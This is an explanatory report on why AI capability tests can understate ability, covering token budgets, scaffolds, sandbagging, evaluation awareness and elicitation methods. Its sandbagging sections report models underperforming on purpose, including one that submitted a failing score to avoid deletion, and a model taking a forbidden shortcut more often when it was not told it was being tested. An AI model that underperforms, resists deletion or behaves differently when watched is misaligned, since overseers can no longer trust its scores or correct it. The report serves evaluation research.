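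The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. For the leading models in its mid-2026 analysis, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. These figures come from a curve fitted to success rates on many tasks, and the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to its difficulty, so the size of the change is more informative than the exact number of hours.

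A low token cap also makes progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated at the lower budget that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper than that would double about every 2.9 months, although AISI's two estimates cover different periods. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and less consistently by using fewer tokens. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

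A smooth curve for a whole benchmark can hide abrupt changes on single tasks. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) found that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task usually falls within a fairly narrow range. The model almost always fails with fewer tokens, and tokens beyond that range add little. The average rises steadily because different tasks have different ranges. A model's failure on a long task at 2 million tokens may therefore be almost useless for predicting its chances at 20 million.

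### Evaluators' scaffolds and commercial ones

Most people who program with models use products such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which their developers have refined for their own models. Evaluators often use simpler scaffolds. The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR's scaffold was "almost certainly worse" than the commercial ones, and that METR's results therefore missed much of the recent progress.

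In February, METR (2026) tested whether two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex, give models a longer time horizon than other scaffolds do. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, which proposes and rates several actions before each step. Neither commercial product gave a significantly longer time horizon. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

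The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage because they are designed for users who check in on the work. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. METR thought that prompts discouraging the models from giving up early might improve the results moderately. The comparison therefore shows that METR's scaffolds were adequate for unattended tests, but it does not show that they match what a programmer and Claude Code can do together.

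Other comparisons found much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites differences of up to 48 points for a single model on a smaller benchmark. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. The most capable model gained the most on the harder tasks, although the researcher had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold.

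Some of these differences may have little to do with the scaffold's quality. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) points out that most such studies run each combination only once, even though ten identical runs on a common software benchmark can differ by up to 6 points. In one study, the same scaffold scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to the benchmark with minimal software and 73.4% when they connected it fully.

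Liu and Han therefore compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the test. They ran seven models in Claude Code, in the open-source product OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. On 45 hard software tasks, a typical change of scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did a typical rerun. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons. No scaffold was consistently the best. The agents had no web access because, in early runs with some of the models, they had downloaded the published solution in 71% of trials.

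The exceptions depended on the model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 14 percentage points more of the hard tasks than mini-SWE-agent did. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set, apparently because it did not let the model continue answers that reached a length limit. A tester could probably fix that easily, so the lower score is closer to a spurious failure than to a lack of ability.

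This evidence suggests that a simple scaffold is usually good enough for coding tests if it works properly with the model and allows a large budget. Tools still matter, since even mini-SWE-agent lets a model run code, and running code made a very large difference on the long reasoning problems mentioned earlier. Fine-tuning can also tie a model to one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records of work in one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another.

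### Academic tests of outdated models

Academic researchers often publish results for models that AI companies have since surpassed, or leave out the settings a reader needs to interpret the score. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit first posted in May and revised in September, measured how common this is. The researchers identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. They used a language model to extract the details and checked its work against a sample they had coded themselves.

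The audit compared the best model in each paper with the best one available when the test took place, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one number. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about 4 points a year. Of the 8,775 papers from 2025, 810 tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, although many of these named the model only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5.

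The size of the gap is uncertain because fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave the test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than average, but the difference is a good reason not to rely on the larger figure. Both figures show that the typical paper tested a model behind the best available.

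An old model may lack an ability that a new one has, so this lag is not in itself an elicitation gap. Missing information about test settings is more relevant. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts reported whether the reasoning mode was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, only 5.6% of full texts reported whether the models had access to any. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so a reader could easily take one poorly elicited result as evidence of what AI cannot do.

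The audit did not repeat any of the tests, so it cannot show how many conclusions would change with a newer model or better settings. It found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions used more outdated models than papers with positive ones.

### Is a score at unlimited cost relevant?

One objection to large budgets is that a system can succeed at almost anything with enough attempts, even if it needs too many to be useful in practice. METR cites AlphaCode, an early programming system whose accuracy rose from close to zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

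The budgets in AISI's tests were limited, however. With a cap of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, which is little compared with the cost of a day or two of an expert's time. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that costs can rise for two reasons. The task may be bigger, in which case a person would cost more too, or the model may need more computing relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second brings the model closer to being too expensive to use. By that standard, the ability to do a task that takes a person 14 hours for a few dozen dollars is relevant, while the ability to do a five-minute task at the same price may not be.

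A tester can make the trade-off explicit by calculating the computing used per success, which is the total used in all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of runs with a limit of 2 million tokens and in 30% with a limit of 50 million. If every run used its full limit, a success would take 40 million tokens on average with the smaller limit and 167 million with the larger one. Many short runs would then be more efficient, provided that they solve the tasks that matter. If the extra successes come from long tasks that short runs never complete, the tester needs the larger limit.

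The relevant budget depends on who might use the ability. A hospital with thousands of routine questions to answer needs to know how well a model performs at a few cents per question. A government assessing whether a criminal group could break into a power company should assume that the group would pay for many long runs, and that the same runs will probably cost less next year. Test reports should therefore plot scores against cost, from small budgets to large ones, so that readers can find the score at the budget relevant to them.

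## Subjects that underperform on purpose

Some subjects have a reason to fail a test. A defendant may avoid punishment by seeming mentally impaired. An AI model might keep an ability by hiding it, if its developer removes abilities that look dangerous. A larger budget or a better tool helps a subject that is trying to succeed, but changing the test may not help here, because the subject is responding to what the tester will do with the result. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. It is harder to notice than a refusal or an early stop, because it can look exactly like an honest mistake.

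### People who feign impairment

A 41-year-old man in Japan stole a few million yen from the inn where he worked. In the psychiatric examination that followed, he answered "I do not know" to nearly everything, including single-digit sums. The examiner, Tsuji, then laid out two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more (*Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering*, 2023). The man chose the wrong set every time, more than ten times in a row. Someone who could not tell would have only a (1/2)^10 chance, or about 0.1%, of making ten straight errors, so he must have known the right answer to avoid it so reliably.

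Psychologists call this a symptom validity test. (Many now say "performance validity test" and use the older name for checks on the symptoms people report.) If a person guesses on n two-choice questions, the probability of getting k or fewer right is

P(X ≤ k) = [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2^n

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. With 50 questions, a guesser gets 25 right on average.

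| Right answers out of 50 | Probability that a guesser scores this low or lower |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 18 | 3.2% |
| 15 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.001% |

A score of 15 is therefore strong evidence that the person recognised many of the right answers. The 0.33% means that about three in every thousand people who were guessing would score 15 or lower, not that there is a 0.33% chance this person was guessing.

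A score far below chance shows knowledge but not motive. A man who thought he should point to the less valuable coins would also have been wrong every time. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (2020), which applies the method to hearing tests, notes that such scores can also come from technical or procedural errors. A reversed answer key would be one such error. The coin test showed only that the suspect could compare the coins, and did not rule out a disability. He had held a certificate of mild intellectual disability since he was 15, and Tsuji thought his real ability was at or slightly above that level.

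The test's main weakness is that it misses people who fake moderately. Somebody who knows all 50 answers and gets 20 wrong on purpose scores 30, which is above chance. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that laboratory studies that looked for scores below chance caught 40% to 60% of the people asked to feign a problem and cleared about 95% of genuine performers. Around 45% to 50% of the feigners said they had mixed right and wrong answers.

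Clinicians therefore also use cut-offs far above chance. The Test of Memory Malingering shows a person 50 drawings, then asks them to pick each one out from a pair. It looks difficult, but even patients with dementia usually score above chance. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* gives a cut-off of about 45. This catches more people who feign impairment, but a score of 40 does not prove that someone knew the answers and avoided them. A 2014 review, *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, concludes that it is still unclear what scores between chance and the cut-off mean, because neurological illness or the test conditions may also lower them.

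Using several tests makes deliberate underperformance easier to detect. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, studied 1,032 people who reported brain injury, toxic exposure or chronic pain, and found that several tests were more likely than one to produce a score below chance. The pattern of answers can also reveal deliberate underperformance. Orthey and colleagues asked students to feign red-green colour blindness and pick the green square from a pair, and made the squares more transparent on some trials than on others. A person who cannot tell the colours apart should be equally accurate at every level of transparency. Accuracy varied with transparency for 10 of the 36 students, compared with 5% of computer-simulated guessers, so the check still missed most of the students.

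All these methods work best when people do not know what the test is for. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* points out that people who notice that a supposedly hard task is easy may realise that it is a check for faking and perform normally.

### Small language models told to underperform

Language models also answer multiple-choice questions, so the same test could in principle expose sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried this in April with three small models of up to about 8 billion parameters. The questions covered physics, law, psychology and economics, and each had ten options, so guessing would get 10% right. Cacioli told the models to "deliberately underperform" and to act like a much weaker model.

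None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse than before, but it favoured options E and F wherever the right answer was, rather than avoiding correct answers. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when it was told to underperform.

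The two models that ignored the instruction to underperform could still avoid correct answers when asked to pick the least likely option. Their accuracy then fell well below chance in most subjects, to as low as 2.4%. They evidently did not treat the instruction to underperform as a request to find the right answer and choose another.

The preference for E and F might have come from the way the benchmark arranges its options. A second experiment, in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), moved the options to different letters. Llama-3-8B still chose E about half the time. It got 72% of questions right when the correct answer was E and 4% when it was A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly. But the result on the main measure, chosen in advance, was ambiguous. Cacioli had required the model to give the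 same letter before and after the move on more than half of the questions, and it did so on 37%, so its answers to single questions were less stable than its overall preference.

Cacioli suggests checking how evenly a model spreads its answers over the letters. This can be measured as

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀) / log 10

where each p is the share of answers that went to one letter. H is 1 if the model uses all ten equally and 0 if it always gives the same one. For Llama-3-8B it fell from 0.97 to 0.68 under the instruction to underperform. A fall like this would be a reason to investigate, but only one small model showed it, and nobody knows how often honest models under unusual instructions would show it too. Larger models may also underperform in other ways, so an even spread of letters would not clear them.

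### Models trained to hide a skill

To test whether elicitation works against sandbagging, researchers need models whose real ability they know, so they train a model to do badly on a task unless the input contains a password. They measure the model's real ability by including the password, then test how much of that ability other methods recover without it.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared three methods on models trained to underperform: prompting, fine-tuning, and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs. It tested ordinary password-locked models and a new type more resistant to elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the real ability of both types, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the resistant type. The paper recommends fine-tuning when testers have the access it requires, and its results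 suggest that combining methods also helps.

A tester may also want to know whether a model was sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team of researchers built five models and another judged whether each was sandbagging. Two of the models underperformed unless they received a password, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on cybersecurity tasks. The other three did not sandbag, although two had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives.

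The testers first spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. One honest model was a copy of the small model they were using as a trusted reference, padded to look larger. They gave a 95% probability that it was sandbagging, partly because they expected more from a model of that size. The rules of the game may have encouraged them to overstate their confidence. An AI tool that read transcripts for them flagged another honest model as suspicious because its score, 49.9%, was so close to half.

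Prompts were a poor guide because some of them, including ones unrelated to the task, also improved the performance of honest models. The testers had more success with probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives in an honest model, so the testers did not rely on them. Later work found that probes also generalise poorly across kinds of deception, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

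The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. On each task they tried, they fine-tuned a model repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. This fully restored Cedar's performance and convinced them that it had been sandbagging. They also became less suspicious of one honest model, but less sure that Oak was sandbagging, which they had rightly suspected before. They ended with two correct judgements out of five, slightly below the two and a half expected from tossing a coin. They had run out of time to train on the cybersecurity tasks. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak improved by about 35 points.

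Honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the small reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models scored nearly perfectly on tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the demonstrated moves. Oak gained 35 points, much more than the 13 that its password unlocked, so the training did more than remove the sandbagging.

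These results suggest that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect. If the training works, someone measuring what a model can do may not need to know why it first scored low. But a developer deciding whether to trust the model does need to know why, and can't determine the reason from a large gain after training alone. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the tested task for now and continuing to work on detection.

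Testers have to demonstrate the right task. Training Cedar on one task usually improved it on others, but training Oak on other tasks did not help it with cybersecurity. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests helped neither. For open-ended work such as research, testers may have no correct solution to demonstrate.

### Habit and choice

These experiments used models trained to underperform, whereas the worry is about a model that works out for itself that a low score would serve it better. The trained models could be harder to detect because they don't have to decide when to fail. A model that does have to decide may write down some of its reasoning, where a tester can read it. In a trial round, the builders made simpler sandbagging models by instructing them to underperform. The testers identified one of the two and wrongly accused none of the honest models.

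A habit of underperforming may also be easier to remove than a choice to underperform. One demonstration was enough to override the habit, but a model with a goal might have a reason to resist training, or might treat it as another test. The study also covered few cases. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same original model, and only one team judged them. The study is good evidence that experienced testers can fail to recognise sandbagging, but weaker evidence that one demonstration would restore the performance of a model that chose to underperform.

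An experiment in *Propensities Please* (2026) is designed to make underperforming more like a choice. A fine-tuned version of Kimi K2.6 is told that it has answered ten questions correctly, and that models with more than ten correct answers will be trained to remove their ability to sabotage research. To avoid this training and stay in use, it has to get the next question wrong. The experiment can show that a model is inclined to underperform on purpose when it has a reason, but not that a low score on some other test was deliberate, because nobody has measured how well the model could have done on that test.

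Some evidence suggests that models do respond to such reasons. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, from a policy research group, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found more strategic underperformance when prompts heightened a model's awareness of being tested. In both cases, the situation gave the model a reason to fail or pushed it towards failing. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that models could sandbag when prompted but that there was not yet evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously. That was in January, and the models have changed since. The lack of known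 cases is only moderately reassuring, given how badly the testers did in the auditing game.

### Models that suspect a test

To sandbag only when it is being tested, a model has to recognise a test, and many models can. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. The researchers regard these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they asked directly. They had to assume that the models answered honestly.

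Smaller open models are worse at telling tests from ordinary use, and their successes depend partly on superficial cues. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 of them. Only 24 beat chance, and the best scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. When the researchers used prompts in which a test could look like a casual chat and a casual request could look like a test, several of the better models fell to about chance, because they had mostly been recognising the format.

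Models also raise the possibility of a test without being asked, though how often depends on the model and the situation:

- In the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published this month, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.
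- An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS.
- Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within months.

These percentages come from different procedures, so they do not form a trend. The figures for Opus 4.6 show that a tester who counts only what appears in a model's output will miss most of what the model recognises.

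Suspecting a test sometimes affects what a model does. In its behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity. The company's automated judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

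In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the effect of adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tested only one added line in one artificial setting. If a tester counted shortcuts as successes, the line would lower the score, but the drop would reflect a change in honesty rather than a loss of ability.

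The evidence on refusals is harder to interpret. Nayan and colleagues found that open models complied with harmful requests about 5 percentage points less often when told that a grader would assess the answer, and about 6 points less often when told that the situation was real. A belief about being tested cannot easily explain both results, so the models may have become more careful when a prompt stressed that the answer mattered.

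None of this shows that suspicion lowers capability scores. Three leading models in the study by Li and colleagues labelled several common benchmarks as tests more than 83% of the time on average, and leading models still do well on many benchmarks, so recognising a test evidently does not make a model fail it. The risk is greater on tests of dangerous abilities, where a model may also predict that a high score will have consequences it tends to avoid. To measure that effect, a tester would have to give a model the same questions with different stated consequences for a high score and compare the number of correct answers. Equal scores would be reassuring only if the model treated the stated consequences as real.

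## Telling a hidden ability from one the test created

A tester who suspects a false negative will change the setup and try again. If the subject eventually passes, the tester may have found a hidden ability. But the new setup may instead have given away the answer or taught the skill, or the subject may have been lucky.

Luck matters more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a subject without the ability has a 5% chance of passing any single version of a test. If the tester tries n independent versions, the chance of at least one pass is

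1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

which is 64% for 20 versions. In the earlier example, a pass on a single test raised the probability that the subject had the ability from 50% to 92%. If all the tester knows is that the subject passed at least one of 20 versions, the probability rises only to about 61%, even if every subject with the ability would manage that.

Versions of a test are rarely independent. A monkey that always chooses the left side, for example, may fail most of them for the same reason, so the chance of passing at least one by luck may be well below 64%. A tester can check for luck by repeating the successful version with new trials, which a subject without the ability would again pass only 5% of the time. Repetition does not help if the version gives away the answer, because the subject will keep passing without the ability.

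### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, read a clock and recognise playing cards, tapping a hoof to give its answers. Some people suspected the trainer was secretly signalling, but Hans also succeeded when the trainer was away. An investigation in 1904 concluded that the abilities were genuine.

In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to his questioners' faces, as Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Hans failed when his questioner was ignorant of the answer, and also when the questioner's face was hidden from him. Questioners unintentionally changed their expression slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps, and he stopped. Even Pfungst, who knew about the cue, could not suppress it well enough to keep Hans from reading it.

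Sending the trainer away had ruled out only a trick by the trainer, since anyone who knew the answer could give the cue. Of Pfungst's two controls, using a questioner who didn't know the answer is more convincing because it changes almost nothing else about the situation, whereas hiding the questioner's face might have upset or distracted the horse. Hiding the face then helps to show where the information came from.

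Some measures that reduce an elicitation gap also make this kind of cueing more likely. A familiar person nearby may calm an animal, and an experimenter who watches the animal carefully can wait until it pays attention, but both give the animal more chances to read a person's face. The person who presents the choice should therefore not know which answer is correct.

### Infants and helpful puppets

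A test can also contain a cue unrelated to the experimenter. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants aged 6 and 10 months a wooden circle with eyes, the climber, that tried and failed to get up a hill. In one scene a helper pushed it to the top, and in another a hinderer pushed it down. When the infants could reach for one of the two characters, most chose the helper. The researchers concluded that infants evaluate others by how they treat third parties. To check whether infants simply like upward movement, they had also replaced the climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself, and infants then chose the two pushers equally often.

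But the climber also bounced when it reached the top, and it did not bounce after the hinderer pushed it down. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), Scarf, Imuta and colleagues varied when the climber bounced, with 16 infants in each condition. When it bounced only at the top, 12 infants chose the helper. When it bounced only at the bottom, 12 chose the hinderer, and when it bounced in both places, the infants split evenly. The parents kept their eyes closed during the choice, and the experimenter who offered the characters did not know which had helped, so neither could have cued the infants the way Hans's questioners cued him.

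In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) replied that Scarf's team had produced a false negative. In the original videos, the climber's eyes pointed uphill. In Scarf's, the pupils were loose and often pointed downhill, so infants might not have realised that the climber wanted to reach the top. If they saw no goal, they had no reason to see one character as helpful. Hamlin tested both sets of videos and then made new ones that separated the climber's gaze from its bouncing.

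| Videos | Climber's gaze | Bounces at the top | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Uphill | Yes | 20 of 24 |
| Scarf's | Not fixed | Yes | 9 of 24 |
| New | Uphill | No | 19 of 25 |
| New | Not fixed | Yes | 12 of 25 |

These results favour gaze over bouncing, but the infants who watched Scarf's video did not show the preference Scarf had found with it. In such small groups, a few infants can change the conclusion. Hamlin also excluded 53 infants who had begun the procedure, about half of them because they were too fussy.

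Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024), including Hamlin, repeated the study in 37 laboratories in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* and found no significant preference for the helper. This is much stronger evidence than any of the earlier experiments, and it makes it likely that the original preference was at least far less general than it had seemed. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, say it is hard to tell whether the infants showed no preference because the hypothesis is wrong, because of the single method that all the laboratories used, or because of something else, such as effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. Testing more infants makes a chance result less likely, but it does not establish what reaching for a puppet means.

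*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that 11-month-olds looked longer at helpers in a different scenario, involving a ball. The researchers had reasons to change both the measure and the scenario, since looking may be more sensitive than a single reach and earlier work had suggested a larger effect in the ball scenario. But this was also another version of the test, tried after several others had failed. The finding needs to be replicated with the same scenario and measure before it can outweigh those failures.

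### Macaques trained with a laser

Macaques usually fail the mirror mark test. Hillemacher and colleagues describe research in which macaques passed after training with a laser that irritated their skin and made a spot they could see in a mirror. The monkeys then also began to use mirrors to inspect parts of their bodies that they could not normally see.

This later behaviour is the main evidence that training revealed an ability. An animal that had only learned to touch a spot of light would have no reason to examine itself when there was no spot. On this view, the macaques already had some sense of their own bodies and only learned from the training what a mirror is for. The irritation also gave them a reason to touch the spot, whereas a harmless mark may not interest a monkey.

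Training may have created the ability, because the monkeys practised the connection that the mark test measures. Each time, they felt something at a place on their body and saw a spot at the matching place in the mirror. Once a monkey has learned this connection, a mirror becomes useful, and the monkey may go on to inspect other parts of its body. Learning often transfers in this way, so the self-inspection shows that the monkeys learned more than a single response, but not that they had the ability before training.

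The disagreement is partly about which ability the test should measure. If it is finding marks with a mirror, the training taught it. If it is recognising oneself, not knowing how mirrors work is an unrelated obstacle, and by removing it the training may have revealed an ability the monkeys already had. To narrow the question, a comparison group of macaques could spend the same time in front of the mirror but feel the same irritation only while the mirror was covered. If they also passed, familiarity with mirrors or an interest in their skin would be enough, without practice at matching a feeling to a reflection.

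### When fine-tuning reveals and when it teaches

Fine-tuning a language model raises the same problem, but the tester knows exactly which examples the model received. If a handful of examples produces a large improvement, they probably revealed an existing ability, because most skills take far more practice to learn. Ten yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2^10, or 1,024, rules. That is enough to show a model which of a thousand familiar tasks the tester wants, but not nearly enough to teach it the vocabulary of a language.

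Improvement after only a few examples is weak evidence of a hidden ability if each example contains a lot of information. A full worked solution may include the step the model was missing, which may be why some honest models in the auditing game improved after training on just one. The tester should ask what a subject without the ability could learn from the same examples and, if possible, train such a subject on them. If an older, weaker model improves just as quickly, the examples probably taught the ability rather than revealed it.

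The tester should also check whether the improvement carries over to problems that the examples do not answer. If it doesn't, the model may have memorised the solutions. Even if it does, the examples may still have taught the skill, since a child who has just learned long division can also divide new numbers. None of these signs is enough alone, but a large gain that carries over to new problems, after only a few examples that contain little of the skill, is good evidence of a hidden ability.

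### Models that learn from their own labels

One way to keep the missing information out of the examples is to have the model label them itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with models that had not been through post-training. They gave a model thousands of statements, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searched for a set of true and false labels that fitted together. The search tried to maximise

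U = αP − I

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Two different answers to the same problem, for instance, cannot both be true. Without the second term, calling every statement true could score well, because the labels would be easy to predict. The search began with a few random labels, added others one at a time and corrected contradictions as it went. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels.

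| Task | Prompt only | Trained on its own labels | Trained on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 48% | 77% | 78% |
| Judging answers to questions about common misconceptions | 60% | 91% | 92% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers | 50% | 68% | 66% |

The outside labels were the correct answers on the first two tasks and one person's judgement on the third. On another task, deciding which of two blog posts was written by a man, the method reached 80% and people managed about 60%, so labels from those people could not have taught the model that skill.

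Wen and colleagues tested whether any roughly correct labels would have worked as well as the model's own. They added random errors to the correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as the model's. The model did worse with these as examples in its prompt than with its own labels, which evidently reflected a consistent idea of what was correct. This is strong evidence that much of the ability was there before the training. The search may still have improved on it, as a student who cross-checks a set of answers may find mistakes they would miss by checking each answer alone.

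The method failed on a task the researchers had designed to be impossible for it. They asked a model which of two poems was better, but secretly counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". The model did no better than chance, because its idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun and its own labels contained no information about the researchers' rule. It could presumably have spotted the word if asked, so a failure with this method does not show that a model lacks an ability.

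More worryingly, the model may find a consistent pattern other than the one the tester wants. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added distracting features to mathematics solutions, such as extra punctuation or a remark that somebody agreed with the answer. They tested several methods, including one related to Wen's that needs less compute. The most noticeable distractions lowered performance. When the models had to judge whether political statements were true, most methods identified the statements' political leaning instead. No method was reliable on any of the difficulties they tested, which also included training sets made up almost entirely of correct examples.

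Like Clever Hans, a model in this position follows a cue the tester did not intend. Canavan and colleagues could detect the problem because they had the correct answers. Someone using the same methods on questions no person can answer would see consistent labels but might not know what the labels measured.

### Leaked test questions

Language models can also pass a test because the questions and answers were in their training data. Mitchell says this seems to happen fairly often. A model may not need to have seen the exact question, because it can piece together an answer from similar ones.

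The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a model can solve 40% of new questions, but has memorised the answers to 30% of a test. Its expected score is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%

An elicitation technique can make the problem worse by helping the model recall what it has memorised. Wen and colleagues point to evidence that some of Alibaba's Qwen models improved on benchmarks even when researchers rewarded their answers at random. Random rewards don't indicate which answers are right, so the training cannot have taught the skill. It brought out something already in the models, but if that was a memory of the test, they would do worse on new questions.

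Wen and colleagues think leaked questions are unlikely to explain their results. They mostly used Meta's Llama models, which did not improve with random rewards. They also changed the format of the questions, and the models scored close to chance before training. The low starting scores do not rule out leaked questions, because a model that had memorised the answers but misunderstood the new format would also start near chance and improve with training. The best evidence is a separate experiment that used the method to help train a general assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. The data for that experiment had not been in the model's original training, and the assistant did about as well on average as one trained with human labels.

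### Whether fine-tuning can set an upper limit

Developers who test for dangerous abilities often want an upper limit, a score that the model will not exceed when people use it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out three conditions that fine-tuning must meet to provide one: a model that would underperform on the test must also underperform on the training tasks, the training must penalise it for doing so, and the penalty must remove the behaviour.

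There are two reasons to expect this to work. Developers can remove refusals with very few examples, apparently because "do not refuse" is a simple rule, and "do not underperform" may be just as simple. The model may also need very little change if the test closely resembles a situation where it already uses the ability.

The argument can fail at each step. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to the test. If the model underperforms on only one of them, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test, so training never directly corrects the underperformance. The developer could train on the tested task, but that may teach the model the skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that evades safety tests by misbehaving only when it sees the date 2024. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to do that, so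 success after such training would be weak evidence of what the original model could do.

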